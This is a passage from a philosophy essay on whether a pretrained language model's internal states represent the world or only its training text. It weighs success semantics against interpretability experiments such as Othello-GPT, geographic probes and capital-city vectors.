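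They do disagree when the record is faulty. Suppose that a chess player forgets to write down one move by each side. The position that follows from the scoresheet then differs from the one on the table, where the later moves are made. One of those moves might be a knight move that is impossible in the scoresheet's position. A model that goes by the scoresheet might give it a probability of 0.001, for a loss of 6.91. A model that has worked out which moves are missing might give it 0.25, for a loss of 1.39. The second model's more successful state represents where the pieces really stood, which no longer follows from the text by the rules of chess. Training on a corpus with many such errors would favour states of this kind. This is a narrow case, but it meets Coelho Mollo and Millière's selection condition fairly clearly, because the information about the real board lowers the loss.

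### The reply that words are only the objective

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the objection that language models can't represent the world because their makers train them only to predict the next word. They accept that pretraining puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the world or the truth, but they hold that representing the world could be an efficient way to meet the training objective. For example, some internal understanding of physics would help a model predict the words in a physics textbook.

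Suppose a textbook exercise is to calculate how long a ball takes to fall 45 metres, taking gravity as 10 metres per second squared. The expected answer is √(2 × 45 / 10) = 3 seconds. A model that can do this calculation will predict the "3" in the solution, and it will also predict solutions to problems that no earlier book has set. But textbook problems usually ignore air resistance, and a real beach ball would take much longer to fall. A model has to follow the simplified physics of the exercise to predict the textbook, but it would do better to allow for air resistance when predicting a laboratory notebook in which students dropped a beach ball and timed it. So the means-to-an-end reply succeeds for text whose writers were recording what happened, and is less convincing for other text.

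Goldstein and Levinstein complain that the objection proves too much, since human cognition also involves a great deal of pattern recognition and statistical learning, and we don't conclude that people understand nothing. This complaint is less effective against success semantics. The corpus-directed argument is that a state's truth condition depends on the learner's kind of success, and people have many kinds, not that learning patterns is a defect. Goldstein and Levinstein also point to abilities that go beyond the training objective, such as learning a new task from a few examples in a prompt. This doesn't help much either. A model may be able to do arithmetic, but in pretraining a correct sum lowers the loss only if the writer got it right too.

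### The octopus and the sensorigraph

The best-known argument that models trained on text can't represent the world is a 2020 thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages by underwater telegraph cable. A super-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but over time it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Its replies resemble B's, but Bender and Koller argue that it doesn't know what the messages mean. It has never come across a coconut, for example, so it has nothing to connect the word with.

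Bender and Koller thought that the octopus would eventually fail, for instance when A asked how to build a coconut catapult, but in Coelho Mollo and Millière's version the islanders may never notice the change. Current language models often give plausible answers to such questions. Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about whether the octopus can represent the catapult, but they suggest that it could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see.

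For success semantics, the octopus's lack of contact with coconuts matters less than what its successes depend on, which changes when it cuts the cable. While it only listens, its situation resembles pretraining. If A reports dark clouds and a rising wind, the octopus may come to expect a message about a damaged roof. The storm causes both messages, as the urn caused both draws, so a state that links them could be about the storm, even though the octopus has no idea what a storm looks like from land. The story is also compatible with the corpus-directed reading.

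Once the octopus begins to reply, its words have consequences. If it tells A how to build a catapult and the catapult collapses, A may complain or stop writing. So if the octopus wants the conversation to continue, it needs to give advice that works with real coconuts. A model in pretraining is not in this position, because nothing it predicts affects the next document.

Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to test whether text is the obstacle. In it, a brain implant called the sensorigraph perfectly records everything a person senses and every movement the person makes, including speech. Millions of people have one from birth, and scientists train a neural network, the S-model, on the recordings. It learns to predict the next chunk, perhaps five seconds long, from those before it, as a language model predicts tokens.

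The S-model learns from an extremely rich record of human experience. Yet Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that it has no more direct contact with the world than a language model does, because it too learns only from data that people generated through their own dealings with the world. On their view, the two models differ in degree, because the recordings carry much more information about the world than text does.

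The corpus-directed argument applies unchanged to the S-model. Its only success is predicting recordings, and facts about recordings settle whether it succeeds, so its states would be about recordings. This may be hard to accept. Suppose someone in a recording reaches for a wax apple. It looks like a real apple at first, but a state that represents it as wax will predict its weight in the hand and its taste much better. Over many recordings, almost all facts about apples would show up. Similarly, someone who lived in Kraków would see the ministers arrive long before most texts mentioned the move.

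So the S-model's record differs from the world less often than text does. It can still differ, as when a person misperceives something and never finds out. If the mere possibility of a mismatch makes a state about the record rather than the world, then the S-model's states are about its record too, and better data would never change that. If it doesn't, we need to know how much mismatch there can be while the state is still about the world, and success semantics doesn't specify this.

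### Brains in vats and beliefs about sensations

A brain in a vat has a similarly indirect connection with the world. On the version of success semantics that Shojaeenejad and Nye defend, the simplest desires are for states of the agent itself, such as a cherry-like taste. Suppose a computer program produces all of a brain's experiences, and the brain tries to pick what it takes to be a cherry. It gets the taste if and only if the program has put a cherry at that point in its simulated orchard. On this view, the brain's success consists in the taste, but its belief is about the program that causes the taste.

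If the program copied a real orchard from a live video feed, the brain's successes would at first depend on real cherries. But when the brain picked a cherry, the program would delete the simulated one and the real one would stay on the tree. The copy and the orchard would then differ, and the brain's later successes would depend on the copy. That is a good reason to say that its beliefs are about the program. This reason doesn't apply to a pretrained model. A model that only predicts doesn't alter the text, so only the writers can make the text differ from the world.

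This version of the theory also raises the question of whether ordinary people's beliefs are about the world or only about their sensations. If all our simplest desires are for states of ourselves, then facts about our sensations settle whether we succeed, and an argument of the same form as the corpus-directed one would imply that our beliefs are about sensations. A child's belief that there is a cherry in the bowl would be true if and only if reaching into the bowl led to a certain taste, so an imitation cherry with that taste would make the belief true.

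The usual defence appeals to the variety of our desires. The child may also want something red to paint, or a stone to plant, and real cherries are what these successes have in common. This defence seemed to fail for a pretrained model because the model has only one aim. But the number of aims can't be the whole explanation, because a single aim can support beliefs about a tree as long as the tree contributes to it in many ways. A woman who wants only pleasure might believe that there is a cherry tree in her garden, and get pleasure from eating the fruit, sitting in the shade and looking at the blossom. Her successes are all measured in pleasure, as a model's are all measured in loss, but nobody would conclude that her belief is about pleasure.

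A model's state for the tree might contribute to low loss in many ways too, by helping to predict a recipe, a complaint about birds and a description of the garden in April. The remaining difference is that the woman's pleasure, unlike the model's loss, doesn't depend on what anyone says about the tree. If all her neighbours thought it was a plum tree, the cherries would taste the same, but a model predicting the neighbours' letters would have lower loss if it expected "plum". So the strongest part of the corpus-directed argument is its point about writers' mistakes. The premise that a model has only one kind of success adds less than it appeared to.

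A defender of the world-directed reading can treat the neighbours' mistake as an unusual obstacle, like the clay in the chicken's gut. This is reasonable where mistakes are rare and people eventually correct them. It is much less reasonable where the mistake is normal, as with a popular myth that hardly anyone has checked, because the successes that shaped the model's state did not depend on the truth. The same model may therefore have some states about chess positions or the locations of capitals and others only about what people say.

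### Meaningful words without meaningful states

The words a model produces might have their ordinary meanings whichever reading of its states is right. Jumbly Grindrod defends this possibility in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. Others had tried to show that models use words meaningfully by asking whether the models meet the conditions for meaningful mental states. Grindrod instead applies two theories of linguistic meaning, Gareth Evans's account of naming practices and Ruth Millikan's version of teleosemantics. Linguistic meaning is distinctive in depending on a language that already exists, so a model's outputs could be meaningful even if the model failed the conditions for having mental states about anything.

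Goldstein and Levinstein separate the question of whether a speaker's sentences mean anything from the question of whether the speaker has beliefs. In their example, someone who speaks no French but sounds out French sentences certainly has beliefs, whether or not the sentences mean anything when that person says them. A pretrained model might be the reverse case, producing meaningful sentences without having states about what they describe.

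Grindrod's approach can't save the world-directed reading, since it takes the meaning of "Warsaw" from the community that uses the name, not from anything inside the model. But it explains why the corpus-directed reading sounds more radical than it is. If the Warsaw state is about what writers write, it can be true while the sentence it leads the model to print is false. In the Kraków example, the state gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.90 and "Kraków" 0.02. If the model completes the sentence about Poland's capital a hundred times after the move, it will wrongly name Warsaw about ninety times and, by luck, correctly name Kraków about twice.

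## Experiments that separate facts about text from facts about the world

As long as writers get a subject right, the corpus-directed and world-directed readings fit a model's behaviour equally well. A state that matches the location of the Polish government also matches what people write about it, and we can't tell from the model's success which match it uses. To find out, we need cases where the text and the world differ, or we need to alter the model so that it matches one better than the other. Several experiments come close to this, although most of the researchers had other questions in mind.

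### Maps inside language models

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether the locations of places can be estimated from Llama 2's activations. They gave the base models the names of 39,585 places and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. Then they fitted a linear probe, which estimates a place's latitude and longitude as a weighted sum of the activations. With the largest model, which has 70 billion weights, the probe's estimates accounted for 91% of the variation in the true coordinates of places not used to fit it. The figure was 86% for places in the United States, but only 36% for places in New York City. Similar probes estimated when historical figures died (84%) and when songs, films and books came out (89%).

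According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, these results suggest that the model's representations "go beyond mere statistical associations". But the statistics of text also contain geographic information, because writers tend to mention nearby places together. A table of how often place names occur together is therefore a rough map. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier researchers who recovered approximate coordinates from such counts, although only for a few hundred well-known cities and with fairly weak correlations. They also cite Louwerse and Benesh (2012), who claim to have done this for Middle-earth using the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. Middle-earth is fictional, so a map of it can only come from the text.

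Gurnee and Tegmark did rule out some less interesting explanations. If the model had only a separate marker for each country, a probe could place every Polish town at the centre of Poland and score well without the model containing a map. So they fitted new probes that left out one country at a time, and tested them on the missing country. With the largest model, these probes placed an average of 16% of all places nearer to a town's true position than they placed the town itself, compared with 7% when the probe had seen the country and 50% for random guesses. They usually put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has learned a map. This doesn't show what the map is based on, because Polish towns also appear in the same sentences as German towns more often than Peruvian ones do.

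*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) applies a newer probe to Gurnee and Tegmark's data on 29,503 works released between 1950 and 2020 and 17,381 American places. It finds curved patterns for time and space in the 7-billion-weight model, which is a more detailed picture than earlier probes gave. But a better probe still shows only that the information is there. As Gurnee and Tegmark point out, the model may not use it.

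### Williams's test

Even if the model does use a pattern, we need to know which of the pattern's matches matters. Williams treats these as separate questions and illustrates the need for use with an example of Shea's. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, and their shades might happen to mirror something in the environment. The shades would represent nothing, because no process in the brain responds to them. To find out whether a model uses a pattern, we can alter it and see whether the output changes. To find out which match matters, Williams proposes a more demanding experiment:

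1. Choose a subject on which the true relations differ from the textual ones, such as countries that writers mention more often with another city than with the capital. Australia and Nigeria are probably examples.
2. Find a layer of the network in which the pattern of activations for countries and cities might match either set of relations.
3. Adjust the pattern so that it matches the true relations more closely. Separately, adjust the original pattern so that it matches the textual relations more closely.
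4. Compare how much each adjustment improves the model's predictions over a wide range of texts.

If the model uses a match with real capitals, adjusting towards the truth should help more than adjusting towards the text in at least one layer. We can also run the experiment in reverse, since weakening the match the model uses should do more damage than weakening the other.

For a pretrained model, "improves" has to mean that the model assigns a higher probability to what people write, not to the true answer. Suppose 95% of encyclopedia entries that name Australia's capital give "Canberra", but only 40% of school essays do, and the rest give "Sydney". When completing one of these essays, an unaltered model assigns each city a probability of 0.5. Adjusting it towards the truth raises the probability of "Canberra" to 0.9, and adjusting it towards the textual relations lowers it to 0.4.

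| Probability of "Canberra" | Average loss on encyclopedias | Average loss on essays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no adjustment) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 (towards the truth) | 0.215 | 1.424 |
| 0.4 (towards the text) | 0.896 | 0.673 |

If we scored the model on geography, the adjustment towards the truth would automatically do better, because it raises the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.9. We would learn nothing about what the model relies on to predict text. If we score it on text, the same adjustment does better than the adjustment towards the text on encyclopedias and worse on essays. It does better overall only if encyclopedias make up more than about 52% of the sample, so the researcher's choice of texts could decide the result. The obvious choice is a sample like the corpus, since training rewarded the model for predicting the corpus.

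Averaging over all texts may also hide the most telling evidence. If a model has one state for the capital and another for how much the speaker knows, adjusting the first towards the truth should improve predictions even when the speaker is wrong. In the quiz transcript, moving the first state towards Canberra should raise the model's probability for "No" as the host's first word after the contestant says "Sydney", without lowering its probability for the contestant's mistake. An adjustment towards the textual relations would make "Yes" more likely.

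But the test can only compare the truth with whichever textual alternative the researcher picks. Word counts are a crude alternative, and a better one, such as "what well-informed writers say", agrees with the truth so often that we could hardly adjust a pattern towards one without also moving it towards the other. If the truth did better than word counts, that would therefore be good evidence against the simplest corpus-directed reading, but not against all such readings.

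### Moving cities

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, ran the experiment closest to this one, using two small pretrained models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. To test next-word prediction, they gave GPT-Neo a city's name followed by "is located in the country of". They took the twelfth-layer activation at the end of the city's name and changed it in 80 small steps, each chosen to move a probe's estimate closer to the city's true coordinates. They then put the altered activation back and let the model finish the sentence.

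This raised the share of correct countries by only 0.18 percentage points. Taking 80 steps in the opposite direction reduced the share to nearly zero. The network's score for the right country rose by 0.0118 on average in the first case and fell by 9.25 in the second. If the other scores had stayed the same, that fall would have divided the odds of the right country by about 10,000.

Chen and colleagues conjecture that GPT-Neo was already close to the best it could do, so extra geographical information barely helped but losing it did severe harm. This is plausible, but there is another explanation. Steps towards the true coordinates stop once they reach them, while steps away can continue indefinitely. After 80 steps away, the activation may not correspond to anywhere on Earth, or to anything that later layers normally receive. That could ruin the prediction whatever the activation represents.

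A related experiment partly answers this worry. Chen and colleagues trained a separate classifier to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer, and found that random changes to the earlier activations did not affect its accuracy. When they moved the activations for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and its scores for Japan, China and South Korea fell, although not by enough to change its answer. This is what we would expect if the model used location, and a shift towards a specific alternative is much more informative than a shift away from the truth.

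Williams objects that Chen and colleagues scored the models on the true country, although training had rewarded the models only for matching text, and that they didn't compare the effect with that of any text-based alternative. The first objection probably makes little practical difference, because few writers put a city in the wrong country. The second matters more. A researcher could draw a map that places cities close together if writers often mention them together. London would probably be closer to New York than to Lille on that map, although Lille is much closer geographically. The researcher could then move London's activation towards its place on this map or on a geographical one, and compare the effects. Without that comparison, the study is good evidence that information about location affects the model's predictions, but it doesn't favour the world-directed reading over the corpus-directed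 one.

Gurnee and Tegmark used the right score in a smaller experiment. They found individual units in the 7-billion-weight model that responded strongly to a place's location, switched them off one at a time, and measured how much the loss rose on Wikipedia articles. Switching off one of these units raised the loss on "Aw", a code for the tropical savanna climate, by 2.107 in an article about a place called Bom Jesus, so the code's probability fell to about an eighth of what it had been. Switching off another reduced the probability of "Europe" to about a seventh in a sentence about Mount Etna.

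These units therefore contribute to predictive success as well as to correct answers. But Gurnee and Tegmark list only the ten passages in which the loss rose most for each unit, so we can't tell how much the units matter on average. And since Wikipedia is usually right about which continent a volcano is on, a unit that tracked what Wikipedia's editors wrote would have given the same results.

### Capital cities

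In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT2-Medium a question about the capital of France with its answer, followed by a question about the capital of Poland. They converted the activations at each layer into a prediction. The top prediction was "Poland" after layer 18 and "Warsaw" after layer 19. The change came from a single vector that layer 19 added to the activations.

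They then tested whether the same vector worked for other countries. They gave the model nonsense such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which leads it to predict "China" next. When they replaced the output of the later layers with vectors from the Polish example, "Beijing" became its top prediction. Across all the countries they tried, the average rank of the correct capital improved from roughly tenth to third. The capital ranked first in 21.3% of cases, and the intervention had no real effect in about 37%.

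Merullo and colleagues suggest that the failures are so common because the model did not form a strong link between some countries and their capitals in pretraining, for example when the corpus rarely mentions the country. The way the model splits a name into tokens also caused errors. Both readings can explain the weak links. A model that has seen little text about a country will be poor at predicting what people write about it, and will also have had little opportunity to learn about the country itself.

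The more revealing cases would be countries that people often write about but associate with the wrong city. If the vector turned "Australia" into "Sydney", it would seem to add something like "the city that writers link with this country", rather than something like "the capital", as it would seem to if it produced "Canberra". Merullo and colleagues counted only the correct capital as a success, so they would have counted "Sydney" as just another miss.

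Their nonsense prompts also separate use of the vector from success in prediction. The best prediction after "table mug free" is "China", because the pattern repeats, so an intervention that makes the model predict "Beijing" raises its loss on that text. The experiment shows that later computations respond to the added vector, which is half of what Williams requires, but it can't show that the vector's match with real capitals explains why the model predicts text well.

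*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) identifies a practical difficulty for experiments that change a model's activations and measure the effect on its loss. A model's activations for "boat" carry information about vehicles and water, but also about the word, such as that it starts with *b* and looks like "coat". According to the paper, much of what the activations contain has nothing to do with meaning, and arithmetic on meanings works only in the part that carries them. Moving a whole activation from "Sydney" towards "Canberra" would therefore change the model's information about spelling as well as about Australia, and either change could affect the loss. The result also means that some of a model's states, such as one for "starts with *b*", have truth conditions about text on any reading.

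### Othello

Board games give researchers much more control. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on records of 20 million computer-generated games of Othello, in which each token is a move. Players take turns to place a disc on a board of 64 squares, and each move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. The model was not given the rules or any picture of the board. Its top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. The rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues left out of training every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, so the model can't simply have memorised games.

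A small neural network used as a probe could tell from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. The same kind of probe had an error rate of 26% on an untrained network. Linear probes did badly, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that they work well if they classify discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. This makes sense for a model that predicts moves, since a player's legal moves depend on which discs are theirs.

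Li and colleagues then altered the model's representation of the board. For example, they could change the square E6 from white to black by adjusting the activations until the probe classified it as black. They had to repeat the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers would otherwise have used unaltered information from earlier in the game. They compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, and concluded that the representation can control the model's output.

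This is strong evidence that the model uses its representation of the board. It also supports an argument about success that can't be made for cities. Suppose a player has ten legal moves, all equally likely, as in the games on which the model trained. The lowest possible average loss is ln 10, or 2.30. If altering the model's board made two of these moves illegal, and the model gave them a probability of 0.001 each and divided the rest equally among the other eight, its average loss would be about 3.05. So the model predicts the record well because its board matches the real one.

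But in computer-generated games, the "real" board is only a consequence of the list of moves. The most serious textual alternative to the board is the set of tokens that can legally come next. Different boards sometimes allow the same next moves, so this set doesn't always identify the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses such cases to test whether a model relies on the board or on the set of legal next tokens.

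They took models pretrained on Othello and trained them further on small, made-up tasks. In each task, every board had a random label of 0 or 1, and the model learned the labels for some games and predicted the rest. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to two games that reached the same position by different routes, and over many tasks it shouldn't consistently give matching labels to games with different positions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a pretrained transformer (the type of network used in most language models) scored 0.70 for treating the same boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An identical network with no pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. So learning to predict Othello moves had not made the transformer rely more on the board, and had made it worse at telling boards apart.

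Vafa and colleagues then showed that the pretrained models were more likely to confuse two boards if the boards allowed the same next moves. When they trained models to output the whole board, the predicted boards were often wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. The models had recovered enough of the board to determine which tokens could come next, as we would expect on the corpus-directed reading.

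In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without labelled examples. They consider this much stronger evidence that models learn the board than the earlier studies provided.

These results are compatible, because a model's activations can contain the whole board even if the model relies on something cruder when it learns a new task. Two boards that allow the same moves now will often allow different ones later, but a model can leave much of the work of telling them apart until then, as it can with the writer's explanation of the urn. Vafa and colleagues chose to measure how a model learns new things rather than what its fixed activations contain. Their results count against the idea that prediction *must* produce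 a general-purpose representation of the board, but they don't show that the states Li and colleagues altered were only about legal tokens.

### Hidden causes

The moves in Othello determine the board, but many facts about the world have to be inferred from uncertain evidence, like the contents of the unknown urn. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on text from artificial sources with hidden states. Their simplest example repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then either 0 or 1 at random. A reader who joins in the middle has to work out where the source is in the cycle. After "01", the next digit must be the random one. After "10", it is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. As with the two urn texts, the odds for the next digit are the same in both cases, but the digit after that is certainly 0 in the first case and is 1 with probability 0.75 in the second.

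For two more complicated sources, Shai and colleagues calculated how likely each hidden state is after every possible sequence, then used linear regression to look for these probabilities in the activations. One source has three hidden states, and its probabilities form a fractal when plotted as points. The same fractal appeared in the activations, and it vanished when the researchers shuffled which point went with which sequence.

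The other source can leave an ideal reader in 36 different states of belief, many of which imply the same odds for the next token. Distances between the model's activations closely matched distances between these beliefs (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit), but not distances between next-token predictions (R² of 0.31). So the model's activations preserved distinctions that made no immediate difference to its output.

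Shai and colleagues explain that each belief about the hidden state also fixes the odds of all future text, and that infinitely many hidden mechanisms can generate exactly the same text. If the model would succeed equally well whichever mechanism was at work, its success can't make its states about one mechanism rather than another, even though the experiment seems to favour the view that the model represents the hidden source. All the mechanisms share the same odds for the text they produce. For artificial sources like these, the experiment therefore supports a corpus-directed reading, on which the model's states are about the whole future text and not just the next token.

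We can give a reason for preferring one mechanism for an urn on someone's desk, because the writer has described the urn and could tip the balls out. The study doesn't cover such cases, and its sources had only three to five hidden states. Shai and colleagues also say they didn't directly test whether the model uses the patterns to update its predictions.

### Orbits without forces

The physics experiment in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* also helps show which facts about the world a predictor needs. Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and encoded the planets' positions as sequences of tokens. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to continue the sequences almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it had not seen.

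Kepler could also predict orbits in the seventeenth century, by describing them as ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses of two bodies and the distance between them. To test whether the transformer had made the same step, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the force on each planet. After training on 1% of the true forces, it did badly on our solar system. They then trained it on 10,000 solar systems and used software to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of galaxies. None resembled Newton's law, and three didn't include distance. For a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the right law every time.

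Success semantics can easily accommodate this result. If success is predicting the next position, a state that represents the ellipse is enough, and nothing in training rewards representing the force. The result is evidence against a common argument for the world-directed reading, that very good prediction must come with an understanding of the underlying causes.

This result is weaker evidence for the corpus-directed reading, because the ellipse a planet follows is as much a fact about the planet as the force on it. The simulated records contained no copying errors or false beliefs, so a state about the orbit and a state about the list of coordinates would always have been right or wrong together. The test was also harsh because the sequences contained very little information about the planet's mass, one of the quantities in Newton's law. A heavier planet feels a proportionally stronger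 pull, so its mass has almost no effect on its orbit. But this can't explain why some of the formulas left out distance, which the model could have calculated from the coordinates.

### Common falsehoods

The records of orbits, Othello games and city locations are nearly always right, which is a drawback in test cases. Popular misconceptions are better in this respect because many writers repeat them.

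The classic evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. They tested models such as GPT-3 and GPT-2 on these questions, which some people answer wrongly because of a myth or misunderstanding. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models usually predict the next token better. Lin and colleagues pointed out that this is expected if models learn false answers from the text they imitate.

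The percentages don't measure how often models repeat falsehoods in general, because Lin and colleagues discarded questions that GPT-3 reliably got right from part of the set, and the models they tested were early ones. But the trend with model size is useful evidence about pretraining, because it suggests that a model can become better at prediction and less truthful at the same time. This supports the arithmetic of the Warsaw example.

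Lin and colleagues scored the models' answers but didn't examine their activations, so their results don't settle what the models' internal states are about. A model that gives a mythical answer may have no state that matches the truth, or it may have one and still predict what a writer who believes the myth would write, as with the speaker who is bad at geography.

Misconceptions would still be a good subject for Williams's test, because some texts depend on the facts and others on what people believe. Many people write that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, but astronauts who describe the view from there don't report seeing it. If a model has a state for whether the wall is visible, we could adjust that state towards the truth and measure the loss on both kinds of text. An adjustment that improved predictions of astronauts' reports without worsening predictions of the myth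 would be hard to explain if the state were only about what most people write.

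## Whether states scored on text prediction can be beliefs

Suppose the experiment with the Great Wall myth showed that one of a pretrained model's states follows the facts rather than what most people write. This would support the world-directed reading, but it might not show that the model *believes* anything about the wall. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) grant for the sake of argument that a model's states can represent the world, but argue that a model trained only to predict text would still have no beliefs.

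### Truth as the standard for belief

Many things carry information without believing it, as tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed. A state can even represent the world without being a belief, as Hofweber and colleagues show with the example of imagining. Imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant isn't defective just because it is false, but a false belief that you are the head chef is defective, even if it makes you more confident in the kitchen. Truth is belief's "standard of correctness", meaning what a state of that kind is supposed to achieve.

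They argue that the states of a pretrained model are judged by a different standard. Pretraining fits the model to its data, so its states are supposed to help produce the right probabilities. A state that does this succeeds whether or not it is true, so it isn't a belief.

They support this with the case of a model that learns its data most efficiently by representing the world in a way that is false but simpler than the truth. They describe the case only in general terms, but crime fiction provides an example. In novels, chloroform knocks people out in seconds, while in reality it takes minutes. Suppose 90% of the passages about it in a corpus come from novels and have "seconds", and 10% come from medical texts and have "minutes". A model that represents chloroform as fast-acting and gives "seconds" a probability of 0.90 and "minutes" 0.10 has an average loss of 0.325. One that represents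 it as slow-acting and reverses the probabilities has an average loss of 2.083.

A larger model could represent the real speed, keep a second state for the type of text, and predict better than either. But a small model may have no room for both states, and then the false picture is the best it can manage. Hofweber and colleagues accept that a true picture would probably help more in general, but they hold that a false one would be flawed only if it led to bad predictions.

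### Separating what a state is about from what it is for

Both this argument and the corpus-directed reading include the claim that pretraining rewards a match with text, so they are easy to confuse. They differ on what the states represent, as the example of Poland's move to Kraków shows.

| After the move to Kraków | What the state is about | Is it true? | Is it defective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw state, corpus-directed reading | What writers put | Yes | No |
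| Warsaw state, if it represents Poland but has a textual standard | Where the capital is | No | No |
| A person's belief that Warsaw is the capital | Where the capital is | No | Yes |

Success semantics has trouble with the middle row. In Ramsey's footnote, a belief of the chicken's kind is useful if and only if it is true. If the chloroform state lowers the loss wherever the model uses it, then the condition that makes it useful holds, and that condition is its truth condition. So the theory implies that the state is true, presumably of how chloroform works in stories, and it cannot allow for a state that is false but useful wherever the model uses it.

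The theory can allow for smaller gaps between truth and successful prediction. For example, if a true state about Poland leads to a wrong prediction because writers haven't heard the news, the theory can treat their ignorance as an obstacle. But it can't treat every use of a state that way, because the state gets its content from its pattern of successes.

Whether this is a fault in the theory depends on whether any states are false but always successful. A builder who treats the Earth as flat and puts up good houses seems to have such a state, but if we look only at the houses, it is just as natural to say that the builder takes the ground to be nearly flat, which is true. The assumption that the whole Earth is flat fails when someone uses it to plan a long flight. Similarly, if a model uses the chloroform state for medical texts as well as novels, it predicts the medical texts badly, which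 is some reason to call the state false. If it uses the state only for fiction, it is hard to see what would make the state false about chloroform.

Imagining is a better example for Hofweber and colleagues, because a daydream can be false without causing any failure. Defenders of success semantics could reply that a daydream depends on beliefs for its content. Someone who imagines being a chef uses the same ideas of chefs and restaurants that they use in beliefs about where to eat, and those beliefs guide action. If none of a pretrained model's states are beliefs, the states can't get their content this way. We would then need a different theory to explain why they are about the world, and Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave that question open.

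So the conflict is not much of an objection to success semantics. It does make the argument's conclusion less general than it sounds, because the states pass its test if they are read as being about the corpus. A state about what writers write is supposed to lead to accurate predictions, and it does so only if it is true of what they write. Truth would then be its standard of correctness, or would at least always coincide with that standard. The argument rules out beliefs about Poland, but a pretrained model could still have beliefs about text.

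### Text chosen because it is true

Hofweber and colleagues allow that language models could have beliefs. Training on human ratings can reward truthfulness, and a camera could make a model's states respond to its surroundings. The third route, training a model on text that developers have selected for being true, matters most here because it needs only pretraining. It wouldn't be enough for the corpus to happen to be mostly true, because truth has to be part of the developers' purpose in building the model.

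This distinction has an odd consequence. Suppose two companies train identical networks on the same encyclopedia, starting from the same weights and processing the articles in the same order. The first company chose the encyclopedia after checking every article, and the second chose it because it was free. The networks end up with the same weights, so every state in one has an exact counterpart in the other. Yet Hofweber and colleagues would allow that the first network might have beliefs, but not the second.

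Success semantics does not support this difference if it rests only on the first company's intentions, because the loss was the same at every step and both models succeed on the same texts. A better defense is to look at why each sentence was in the corpus. If an article had named the wrong capital, the first company would have corrected or removed it, so the article's truth helps explain why training strengthened "Warsaw". The second company would have kept the error. But the encyclopedia's editors also check facts, so truth helps explain the second model's states too, only less reliably. On this account, the difference between the companies is one of degree.

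Curators, like people who rate a model's answers, can select only what they believe to be true, so if they all share a misconception, their selection will put it in the corpus. Hofweber and colleagues raise this doubt about ratings. They raise a similar one about cameras, which may connect a model only with how things appear, and note that philosophers have long had the same worry about human perception. They leave open exactly what a state needs for truth to be its standard.

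### The parallel with evolution

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, and again in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue against Shanahan's view of the bare model on the grounds that a system may track the truth as a means to some other goal. People have beliefs, for example, even though natural selection rewards reproduction rather than truth. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, similarly accepts that engineers train models on their success at prediction but thinks that calling them "just" next-token predictors underrates them.

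In this form, the parallel doesn't affect Hofweber and colleagues, who already allow that states serving prediction can be accurate. It becomes an objection only if we apply it to standards of correctness. If a state is supposed to do whatever the process that shaped it rewards, then human beliefs are supposed to help people reproduce, and a false belief that does so isn't defective.

We can easily imagine natural selection favouring beliefs that are usually false. Suppose that 5% of rustles in the grass come from predators, that running away uses 1 unit of an animal's energy, and that an animal that stays put when there is a predator loses 100 units. An animal that always runs loses 1 unit per rustle, while one that always stays loses 5 on average. If the animal has to treat all rustles alike, selection favours taking each one to be a predator, which is wrong 95% of the time. If one of our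 ancestors had believed "there's a predator" at every rustle, the belief would usually have been false, and defective for that reason, however much it benefited their descendants. So either people have no beliefs of this kind, or a state can have truth as its standard even though the process that shaped it rewarded something else.

One could reply that parts of an organism have functions of their own. Hearts exist because they helped animals reproduce, but their function is to pump blood. Similarly, the ability to form beliefs might have the function of getting things right, because getting things right usually helped animals reproduce. This explains how human beliefs can aim at getting things right, but it undermines the argument about models. If a state for capital cities survived training because it matched the real capitals and this lowered the loss, matching the real capitals could be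 its function, even if only as a means to lowering the loss. Hofweber and colleagues insist that the goal of such a state is still learning the data, but they would need to explain why the goal of our own beliefs isn't then reproduction.

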